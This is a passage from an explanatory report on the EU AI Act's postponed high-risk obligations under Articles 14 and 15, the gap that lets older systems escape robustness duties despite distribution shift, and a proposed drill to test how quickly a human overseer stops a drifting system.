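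These duties would originally have applied from 2 August 2026 to systems for uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU product law. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
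|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act | Recruitment, credit, education, biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under existing EU product law | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement partly reflects delays to the technical standards that will explain how to comply. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a minimum accuracy or a test, so these standards will matter a good deal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies following the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. But Legal 500 warns that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The 44 auditing requirements might help companies prepare, although the researchers did not match them systematically to the Act's provisions.

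The Act also leaves a gap for older systems. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have their own rule. A distribution shift changes the data a system receives but not its design. A recruitment model sold in mid-2027 could therefore be much less accurate by 2029, because the applicants have changed, without having to comply with Article 15.

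Article 14 requires that people be able to stop a system, but someone who can stop it may not do so in time. A company could test this with a drill in which it feeds the system data recorded after a known distribution shift, without warning the person on duty. It would measure how long she takes to notice and how many wrong answers the system gives before she stops it.
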